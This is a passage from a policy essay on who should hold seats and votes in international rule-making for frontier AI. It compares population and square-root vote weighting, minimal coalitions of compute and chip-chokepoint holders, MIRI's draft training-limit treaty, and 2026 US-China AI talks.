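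Each government would also have a reason to exaggerate its stake. In the five-state example, suppose B reports a stake of 21 instead of 20. B, C, D and E would then hold 51 out of a total of 101, and A could no longer block them. A would report a higher stake in response, and so would the others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that weighted voting is no easier to manipulate than ordinary voting once the weights are fixed. But governments could still manipulate the weights before then by exaggerating their stakes.

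One remedy is to give every participant the same total number of votes and let each divide them among decisions. Angell and Huseby take this idea from Goodin and the political theorist Ana Tanasoca, who proposed it for individuals. Suppose each state had 100 votes a year. A state that used 60 of them on model withdrawals would have only 40 left for everything else, which would discourage it from exaggerating its stake, and no official would need to measure stakes. Angell and Huseby reject the scheme as an ideal because a person affected by many decisions would have less say in each than a person affected by few. For AI, this might penalize poor countries that depend on foreign systems in several areas. Angell and Huseby accept that the scheme would be easier to run than their own, which might require officials to collect intrusive data about people's lives. That advantage seems important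 for a forum of states.

### Population and the square root

If every person had the same stake in a decision, a country's total stake would be proportional to its population. Governments could agree on population figures far more easily than on how much each country has at stake.

Penrose's square-root rule produces a less lopsided distribution. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed it for the General Assembly in 1946, when many people hoped the UN would grow into a federal world government (Machover, 2007, *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*). He wanted each citizen to have an equal chance of influencing the result through their own government.

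If everyone in a country voted yes or no by tossing a coin, the chance that one person's vote would break a tie would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. That chance would be about 1 in 11,500 in Germany and 1 in 23,400 in the United States, which has roughly four times as many people. An American would have about half as much influence over the American delegate as a German would have over the German one. To make up for this, the United States would need about twice Germany's voting power, not four times.

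The table applies the three rules to an imaginary body of six states. The populations are 2026 figures from the statistics site Worldometer. Its shares of world population match the UN projection of 8.3 billion people in *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED.

| State | Population (millions) | Equal votes | Population votes | Square-root votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
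| India | 1,477 | 16.7% | 40.0% | 29.5% |
| China | 1,413 | 16.7% | 38.3% | 28.8% |
| United States | 349 | 16.7% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Nigeria | 242 | 16.7% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Japan | 122 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 8.5% |
| Germany | 84 | 16.7% | 2.3% | 7.0% |

India and China together could outvote the other four under either weighted rule. In a body open to every state, they could not pass anything alone, but if votes were weighted by population they would hold almost 35 percent, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

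The square-root rule depends on the coin-tossing assumption. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, tested a version of it for choices along a scale, such as how strict a regulation should be. They found that square-root votes give people equal influence if voters' opinions are independent, but that votes in proportion to population quickly become fairer as opinion divides along national lines. People in one country share news media, an economy and often a view of foreign technology companies, so opinion on AI is probably closer to being divided along national lines than to being independent.

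Politicians have shown little interest in the square-root rule. Poland pressed for it at a European Union summit in June 2007 but had almost no support. Machover, who supports the rule, suggests that its advocates should at least be flexible about the size of the majority required. He calculates that square-root votes in a 27-member council would give close to equal influence at any threshold between about 55 and 69 percent.

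Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) would amend the UN Charter to weight General Assembly votes by a formula that includes population and the size of a country's economy, so that votes reflect members' relative significance and influence. This differs from weighting votes by how strongly each country is affected, since a country with a large economy may be better able to protect itself.

### Could a formula measure exposure to AI?

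Weighting votes by population ignores the differences in exposure that made proportional votes attractive. A formula for AI could try to include the jobs a country might lose, its risk of cyberattack, the weakness of its public institutions and its dependence on foreign models.

These measures would probably favour different countries. Rich economies have more of the office work that language models can do, while poorer ones often have fewer public servants to investigate a harmful system or help people who lose their jobs. A country that has put its health records online has more data for attackers to steal, though it may also defend that data better. Anyone combining the measures would have to decide how much weight to give lost jobs relative to hacked hospitals.

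The 2026 breach of Australia's health statistics database shows that wealth and strong institutions do not guarantee safety. One breach is not enough evidence, however, to judge whether Australia is more exposed than Indonesia. Okolo and Raji describe a wider pattern of dependence in poorer states, but they do not establish how many votes each should have.

Computing power is easier to count. Suppose a formula gave each country votes in proportion to its dependence, measured as the percentage of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers that lies outside its borders. On the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States would score 25 and China 85. The other 191 UN members have about 10 percent of that power between them, so their average score would be above 99. Nearly every state would have about the same number of votes, as in the General Assembly, while the United States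 would have about a quarter as many as most. The formula would treat Germany and Malawi almost alike, although Germany can afford to buy computing power and Malawi mostly cannot.

Even a much better index would measure a country's exposure to AI in general, not its stake in a particular decision. A country that is highly vulnerable to cyberattack might have little at stake in a rule about AI tutors. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires stakes to be measured anew for each decision, which a yearly index cannot do. The index could still help a forum decide whom to consult first or where to send money and technical help, since small errors matter less in those decisions than in a close vote.

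### Stakes in a global catastrophe

Differences in how exposed countries are matter less as the possible harm becomes larger and more widely shared. A country's total stake is its population multiplied by the average stake per person, and that average would be almost the same everywhere in a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

Suppose a rule on AI would spare each of Germany's 84 million people 1 unit of everyday harm and each of Tanzania's 73 million people 3 units, because Tanzania has fewer ways to protect people. Tanzania's total stake would be 2.6 times Germany's, so if votes were proportional to stake, it would get 2.6 votes for each German vote. Now suppose the rule would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe that nobody could escape, and that this reduction is worth another 100 units to each person. The average stake would then be 101 units in Germany and 103 in Tanzania,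 and Tanzania would get 0.89 votes for each German vote, close to the 0.87 that population alone would give.

Giving people not yet born a share of power would strengthen this effect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the whole electorate, not only parents, should exercise that share for them. If everyone alive holds an equal part of it, the portion of each person's stake that is the same for everyone grows.

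The result is weaker for disasters that some people could survive. An engineered pandemic might kill a larger share of the population in countries with few hospitals, so people's stakes would again depend partly on how vulnerable their country is. The costs of prevention are also unequal. If a rule would cost Americans a great deal and reduce the danger only slightly, their stake per person might be the largest in the world, and proportionality would give them extra votes to oppose it.

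Where the shared danger dominates, votes by population would not help all the states that ask for a larger role. Africa's 54 UN members have 28 percent of the votes in the General Assembly, but Africa has only 19 percent of the world's people, according to INED. Barbados, whose prime minister wants every state to help shape the rules, would have almost no votes. The United States would have about 4 percent, although a limit on training frontier models would achieve little without US participation.

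## The argument for the smallest coalition that can do the job

A limit on training frontier models cannot work without the United States, but it could work without Barbados. Defenders of the capability-holder principle build on that difference. They want a minimum effective coalition, meaning the smallest set of parties whose joint compliance achieves a rule's purpose even if everyone else stays out. The argument has five premises:

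1. Whether a rule succeeds depends on what a few actors do.
2. Governments can identify those actors.
3. Each extra member makes bargaining more costly.
4. Outsiders cannot undo what the members achieve.
5. Leaving outsiders out wrongs nobody, or wrongs them less than a failed rule would.

Therefore a body that makes rules for frontier AI should admit the actors on whom the rule depends, and nobody else.

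A supporter of the all-affected principle can accept that few actors matter and that large meetings are slow, so the disagreement is about premises 4 and 5. These two premises are in tension. The surest way to stop outsiders from undoing a rule is to restrict what they can buy or build, but the more the members restrict outsiders, the harder it is to argue that excluding them wrongs nobody.

Premise 2 is also less secure than it looks, because the list of necessary actors changes with the rule. A limit on training needs the states with the largest data centres, while a limit on chip exports also needs the states that make chips and chipmaking machines. Governments can still count chips more easily than they can measure a country's stake in a decision.

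### Olson, Kahler and Naím

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often achieve shared goals that large ones don't. Suppose a programme of safety tests costs 10 and is worth 100 to the world. A state that receives 20 percent of the benefit gains 20, so it would pay for the whole programme alone. If a hundred states receive 1 percent each, none would pay for it alone, and each would rather leave it to the others. Members of a small group can also see who is shirking. Olson added that large members tend to pay more than their share while small ones benefit for free, a complaint the United States could make about AI safety.

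Olson was explaining who acts. He did not show that those who act should decide for everyone else, which needs a separate argument.

Premise 3 rests partly on arithmetic. Five governments form 10 pairs that might need to settle a difference, and 193 governments form 18,528. In a 1992 article, *Multilateralism with Small and Large Numbers*, the political scientist Miles Kahler found that great powers had often done the real bargaining among themselves inside postwar institutions formally open to many, a practice he called minilateral. But he also studied large negotiations, such as those on the law of the sea, and concluded that states had found ways to cope with their numbers. If 193 governments speak through ten blocs, for example, the 18,528 pairs shrink to 45. The real saving is smaller, because governments in the same bloc still have to agree with one another, but the number of members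 alone still makes agreement look harder than it is.

Moisés Naím, then the editor of *Foreign Policy* magazine, recommended minilateralism in 2009. Tired of failed summits, he proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. He thought this "magic number" varied by subject, from about a dozen for African poverty to 21 for nuclear proliferation. Naím expected the excluded countries to object, but argued that they would gain more from an agreement within a small group than from another failed attempt to include everyone.

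Naím's group of a dozen countries to address African poverty included the African countries most in need as well as the big donors. People who cite him in support of a club of AI powers tend to overlook this. By the same reasoning, a small body on AI could include a few states that depend heavily on foreign models, if their knowledge or consent would make its rules work better.

### Barrett's small coalitions

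No international authority can force a sovereign state to stay in a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), which treaties states would choose to join and stay in. People often cite his answer in favour of small groups, but it is more discouraging than that use suggests.

A simplified version of his model has ten identical states. Each can take a precaution that lowers its own payoff by 2.5 but raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. No state acts alone, because it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1. If three states act together, each gains 3 and loses 2.5, so each comes out 0.5 ahead. If one of them leaves, the other two would each lose 2.5 and gain only 2 by continuing, so they stop as well, and the one that left loses its 0.5. A coalition of three is therefore stable.

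A coalition of four is unstable. Each member gains 1.5, but a state that leaves gains 3, because the other three carry on and it no longer contributes. The same incentive to leave breaks up every larger coalition.

If the precaution instead costs 8.5, acting is worthwhile only when at least nine states take part, and a coalition of nine is stable for the same reason as the coalition of three.

| Cost to each state | Stable coalition | Total gain if all ten act | Total gain from the stable coalition |
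|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 states | 75 | 22.5 (30%) |
| 8.5 | 9 states | 15 | 13.5 (90%) |

The stable coalition is small when states would gain most from cooperating. If a precaution is valuable and imposes little burden, even a few states will find it worth taking, so the others can rely on them and stay out. Barrett found the same pattern in his fuller model, where large coalitions tend to hold only if full cooperation would be little better than no cooperation.

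Unlike Naím's coalition, which needs no other members, Barrett's stays small because others won't join, and it misses most of the possible gain. His result gives no reason to think that a few members are enough, but it does suggest reducing what outsiders gain by staying out, for instance with trade penalties, which he later studied.

The gravest AI dangers may not fit this model, in which every state's precautions add some safety whatever the others do. If one uncontrolled system anywhere could cause a catastrophe, precautions in nine states might add little safety while a tenth took none. Suppose only three states can build such a system, and each gains 10 from safety but gives up 4 to take precautions. A state that leaves the coalition destroys the safety for everyone, including itself, and loses a net gain of 6. It can no longer benefit from the others' precautions without taking its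 own. This favours a coalition of capability holders, but only if no member expects a larger gain from building the system first.

### How many actors cover 80 or 95 percent?

Suppose twelve actors hold all the world's frontier compute. A has 55 percent, B has 20, C has 8, D has 6 and E has 4. The other seven have 1 percent each.

A rule that must cover 80 percent of the compute needs a coalition of at least three, because A and B together have 75 percent and either C or D takes them past 80. Raising the requirement to 95 percent increases the minimum to seven, because the five largest actors reach only 93 percent and need two of the small ones. The number of pairs that might have to bargain then rises from 3 to 21.

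One refusal can change these answers completely:

| Who refuses | Smallest coalition for 80% | Smallest coalition for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 7 |
| One small actor | 3 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 10 |
| C or D | 3 | Impossible |
| B | 11 | Impossible |
| A | Impossible | Impossible |

If B refuses, the other eleven actors together hold exactly the required 80 percent of the compute, so a rule that needed three signatures now needs all eleven. A negotiator who had ignored the seven small actors would have to win over all of them, and any one could demand concessions in return for signing. If the threshold were 95 percent, even D, with 6 percent of the compute, could block the rule.

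According to the UN scientific panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so together they would pass the 80 percent mark but not the 95 percent mark. Whether two states are enough therefore depends on which mark is used, and that depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to make most models safer for their users, 80 percent might be enough. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular kind of system, the amount of computing power outside the coalition matters more than the percentage inside it.

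### A draft agreement led by two states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

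The draft sets its limits by the number of computing operations used to train a model. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither below 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would prevent anyone from training either again. People could keep using existing models.

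To enforce these limits, the members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². Chip tracking would therefore help enforce the upper limit much more than the lower one, for which the members would have to rely more on informants and intelligence services. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let developers do more with fewer chips.

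An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later admit other states with power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues defend the small council with a version of premise 3, arguing that the fewer parties must consent to a change, the faster the agreement can adapt.

They do not rely on premise 4, however. They write that a halt must cover all countries to be effective. Without enforcement elsewhere, a deal between the United States and China would fail once the next developer caught up, which they think would probably take a couple of years. The arithmetic supports this concern, since a state outside the agreement with 10,000 H100 chips, roughly the contents of one large data centre, could complete a banned training run in a little over a day.

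In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a single reckless project in a non-member state could cancel out every member's sacrifice. It also lists less dramatic dangers. Members might secretly move research to countries outside the agreement. Researchers might emigrate, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful would matter. Companies outside the agreement, free of safety costs, might undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to leave. Members would also have to pay to monitor all the non-members, which would be most expensive at the start, when the fewest members shared the bill.

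The essay's remedy is to reward members and penalize non-members, much as Barrett's result would suggest. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer members would also get technical help. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and could not export AI services to members. The team argues that this could work before everyone has joined, because so few companies can make advanced chips. It wants membership at least as wide as that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined.

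The draft therefore binds almost every state but gives only two a vote. Members could also enforce it against states that never sign. If any country moved towards superintelligence, they could impose sanctions, then interfere with its computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. Outsiders would then face force under rules they had no part in writing, so even the all-subjected principle would give them a claim to a say.

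MIRI could use the second half of premise 5 to answer that extinction would wrong them more. That answer is powerful if MIRI's estimate of the danger is right, but it justifies only the exclusions that success requires. Two governments might need to keep the final decision to themselves to act quickly. It is much harder to see why they would need to refuse a hearing to a country whose data centres they planned to inspect. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan warned the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". A coalition that denied chips to non-members would be using safety measures in this way, whether or not that was justified.

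### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments that MIRI would put in charge have so far agreed on much less, and their talks show that bargaining can be hard even between two parties. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists as an encouraging sign. That statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

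US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, then held no official AI dialogue for two years. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The new talks opened in New York in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

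Later that week Xi visited the White House. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. According to Xinhua, Xi stressed human control over the technology and said the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The White House then announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI") and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The announcement left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

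On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

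Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to set AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. The same day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

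The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting is vaguer. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor a military commitment, though China may well have agreed to both in private.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
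| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Agreed in November, without a definition | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November | A general call for human control of AI |
| Limits on training, or inspections | No mention | No mention |

The accounts from Shenzhen also do not describe a formal session of the Dialogue, which the two governments had planned for November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

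MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted the talks to stay modest. They recommended that the two countries exchange technical practice on matters such as cyberattacks and weapons misuse, without negotiating a deal or discussing export controls. This is a sensible way to get two rivals talking, but it leaves out the subjects on which a coalition of capability holders would have to bind its members.

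Two states created an incident channel within months, which the UN's Global Dialogue, with its 193 members, has not done. This is weak evidence for premise 3, because a promise to pass on warnings requires little of either state, and they have not shown that they can agree on anything more demanding. The channel also serves only its members. If another American AI agent broke into an Australian health database, the announced arrangement would not require the United States to warn Australia.

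### Vetoes and the temptation to race

If a coalition contains only the members it needs, it fails when any one of them leaves, so every member has a veto and can demand concessions for staying. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests at the September summit. China could ask for looser controls in return for accepting limits on training, and the United States might then have to choose between its lead in chips and a safety rule.

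A coalition slightly larger than the minimum is less vulnerable to one member's threat to leave. In the invented example, A, B and C can cover 80 percent of the compute, but C can threaten to leave. If D joins as well, neither C nor D can defeat the rule by leaving alone, though there are three more pairs that might have to bargain. Adding members can't protect the rule against A's departure, because no combination of other actors can replace A.

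Opening the forum to everyone wouldn't remove A's veto either, because that veto comes from A's chips rather than its seat. It might add vetoes if every delegation had to accept the text. Careful procedure can help more than adding members. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body could change the training limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, and the change would last for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. A government that wanted to block the change would have to object to a limit already in force, which is harder than withholding consent.

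The other worry is that limiting membership to the states that hold the capability lets those with the strongest motive to race write the rules. The United States and China might give up a great deal by promising not to train a dangerous model, while a country with no large data centres gives up nothing. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much in global competition that strong joint action is very difficult.

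How tempted a government is to break the agreement depends partly on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose a state values winning the race at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If it thinks racing alone carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, it expects to gain 5 by breaking the agreement. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to lose 10. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. They hope leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Without that change, the coalition they propose would probably never form.

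Inspection can deter even the more confident government. Suppose inspectors have a 70 percent chance of catching a violation before the government gains anything or endangers anyone, and the penalty is a loss of 3. A government that breaks the agreement then has a 30 percent chance of getting the expected gain of 5 and a 70 percent chance of losing 3. On average it loses 0.6, so it does better to comply. This is why so much of MIRI's draft is about finding chips.

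The coalition must include the two states most likely to race, because the rule works only if they hold back. But if they write the rules alone, they may also agree to loosen them. Each might prefer a higher training limit that brings its companies more profit and puts everyone in a little more danger, and no other state would have a vote to stop them. Governments with no chance of winning the race have less reason to accept that bargain. They could supply some of the inspectors, or have a right to see the inspectors' findings and demand an explanation when the limits rise, and the two leading states could still keep the final vote.

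## Who would sit at the table under each principle

"The states that hold the capability" could mean only the United States and China, six states, or more than forty, depending on whether a state has to host a frontier developer or can also qualify by controlling a step in chipmaking or supplying something else the industry needs. If only the United States and China wrote the rules, governments with about 21 percent of the world's people would decide for everyone else. The all-affected principle is ambiguous too, because giving every UN member a seat would still leave out some of the people AI affects.

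### Frontier developers and chip chokepoints

Under the narrowest test, a state must host a developer at or near the frontier. Only the United States and China clearly pass. Poleg finds from a database of notable models that the two countries now account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

South Korea has the best claim to a third seat. Its science ministry counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The paper adds that the Korean models don't match the best from either country. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent company.

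A wider test also admits states that control a chokepoint, a step in chipmaking that very few companies can perform. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It list several chokepoints. The figure for Nvidia comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Step | Who performs it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power | United States |
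| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan |
| Building the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies | Mainly South Korea |

Japan belongs on the list for its chemicals, optics and production equipment, though no single Japanese company dominates the trade as ASML does. That makes six members: the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Together they have about 24 percent of the world's people, only slightly more than the United States and China alone. The main gain from adding the other four is control over the supply of new chips.

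In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares this supply chain with the one for nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, lists dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield concludes that international rules for frontier AI can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

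The comparison is good evidence that a small group could control new chips. Every advanced chip must pass through every step, so the coalition can control the flow by holding just one narrow step. It can do less about chips that companies have already bought. Belfield also accepts that the case would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power.

The same concentration gives some governments a veto. A government that hosts the only maker of a product can wreck an agreement about it, which no single government could do if 59 manufacturers in many countries made the product. The United States also has some power over other states' chokepoints because, as Brookings notes, its export rules cover certain chipmaking machines built abroad with American technology. Both the United States and the Netherlands therefore have a veto over those machines.

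### Where the computing power is

The UN scientific panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, match the research group Epoch AI's figures for May 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that, counting AI chips in general, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

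According to the newer figures, 18 percent of the computing power is outside the two countries, not 10 percent. Stanford HAI estimates the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so 18 percent would be roughly three million. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could still cover most frontier training, but it could not by itself stop a determined project elsewhere.

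China's share is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power. The 10 percent figure relies partly on customs records. If those records did not include any smuggled chips, China's share would be closer to 15 percent.

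The American lead is larger still among the biggest sites. China has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

These figures show where the chips are but not who controls them. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are abroad. Ownership also doesn't determine which models run on the chips. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also helps its Chinese competitors spread. A government that hosts a foreign-owned data centre may have no say over the models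 inside, but it controls the electricity supply and can admit inspectors. That may be enough to earn it a seat when a rule depends on inspection.

### Data centres, open models and minerals

The widest capability test adds three kinds of state: hosts of large computing capacity, developers of strong open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and suppliers of critical inputs. A cautious version might add ten states to the six:

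- Malaysia, where companies plan large data centres
- the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, for the energy and money that data centres need
- France, home of the model developer Mistral
- Britain and Israel, for chip design
- India, for its engineers and mineral processing
- Australia, DR Congo and South Africa, for minerals

Someone else could easily draw up a different sixteen, because AI depends on so many things that the test has no natural stopping point. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and profiles 47 countries and territories. If all of them qualified, the table would seat 46 UN members and Taiwan. Only three of Africa's 54 UN members would have seats (Algeria, DR Congo and South Africa). Kenya and Nigeria would be left out, as would Barbados.

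Liu and Turobov also show why counting positions in the chain can mislead. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions, but only one of those activities takes place there. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four activities, including chip assembly and testing, take place in Vietnam. A test based on headquarters would therefore favour Switzerland, and one based on factories would favour Vietnam. Neither a company's headquarters nor its factories prove that the government of that country controls the activity.

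The minerals claim is the most contested part of the wide test. Jahangir and Hendrix record that DR Congo and South Africa both brought up their minerals at the UN in September, and that South Africa's foreign minister also wanted more of the processing to happen in Africa.

DR Congo's cobalt gives it only a weak claim to a seat in negotiations over a limit on training frontier models. The country mines well over half of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries. If it stopped exporting cobalt, existing data centres would keep running. A coalition could enforce a training limit for years without the Congolese government's help.

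Mineral producers have a much stronger claim to a seat in a body that deals with supply chains. The members of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, depend on minerals from countries outside it, and Australia and India cannot meet the need alone, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Australia's minerals are the usual explanation for its place in the group. If minerals qualify Australia for a seat, they should qualify DR Congo too, unless the real criterion is something else, such as political trust. The article proposes a fund to build refineries in mineral-producing countries, which would meet South Africa's demand for local processing but not its demand for a share in making the rules.

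### Taiwan, which no chip agreement can do without

No coalition could limit the supply of advanced AI chips without Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of them. But Taiwan has no UN seat, because Beijing regards the island as part of China and has held China's seat since 1971. In September 2026, the UN ambassadors of five of Taiwan's diplomatic allies asked Secretary-General Guterres to include Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations*, 2026). Its allies have made such requests for years without success.

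Taiwan is a problem for both principles. A universal forum of UN members would exclude its 23 million people, whom the all-affected principle should include because they are exposed to AI like everyone else. The capability-holder principle gives Taiwan one of the strongest claims in the world to a seat, but it also requires including China, which will not sit with Taiwan as a fellow state, so the six-member coalition might be unable to meet.

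The World Trade Organization admits both states and "separate customs territories" that run their own trade policy. This let Taiwan join in 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, a few weeks after China. A body for frontier AI could similarly admit any authority that licenses the export of advanced chips, without deciding whether it is a state. China accepted the trade formula when it badly wanted to join the organization itself, and might be less flexible about AI. But it has some reason to want stable rules for chips, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in their supply as the United States.

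Even Washington has not given Taiwan a full place at the table. Taiwan attended the Pax Silica summit in June 2026 but did not sign the group's declaration, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). The State Department said Taiwan's advanced manufacturing is key to the AI revolution. China isn't a member of Pax Silica, so Beijing's refusal to sit with Taiwan cannot fully explain this. Rule-makers could instead deal directly with TSMC, though giving a company a seat raises other problems.

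### One European seat or several

The European Union makes it harder to decide who gets a seat under each principle. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, but Dutch companies trade within a single European market. A Dutch seat would let one government negotiate over those machines, while an EU seat would give the 26 other member governments a say in the holder's position. With an EU seat, the other members of the coalition would have fewer parties to bargain with, but they might have to wait while the Europeans agreed among themselves.

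EU members don't always agree quickly. Brookings reports that France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) states that the Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU. Germany and Greece also signed for themselves that month, so they are covered by both their own signatures and the EU's, while France is covered only by the EU's. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a coherent European semiconductor policy reduces the continent's bargaining power, despite ASML.

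In a universal forum, Europe has the opposite incentive. EU members hold 27 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, or 14 percent, but have only about 5 percent of the world's people. They would lose influence by merging those votes into one.

### Pax Silica as a working list

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI and depend less on China. Pax Silica doesn't make rules for frontier models, but it shows whom a powerful government invites when it says it chooses partners for what they can supply.

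The first seven countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 for a separate statement on expanding access to AI. The largest increase came in June, when the State Department announced nine new parties at once, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

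Analysts disagree about how Washington chose the members. The Atlantic Council article describes the membership as "geared toward capabilities", with Japan and South Korea bringing chip manufacturing and Sweden bringing 5G equipment. In January an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, called the criteria unclear, noting that Taiwan, Germany, France and Italy were missing while Singapore and Israel had joined without holding a significant chokepoint. It concluded that alignment with Washington mattered more than technology. Consistent with that view, an academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Britain was included for standards-setting and "intelligence alignment".

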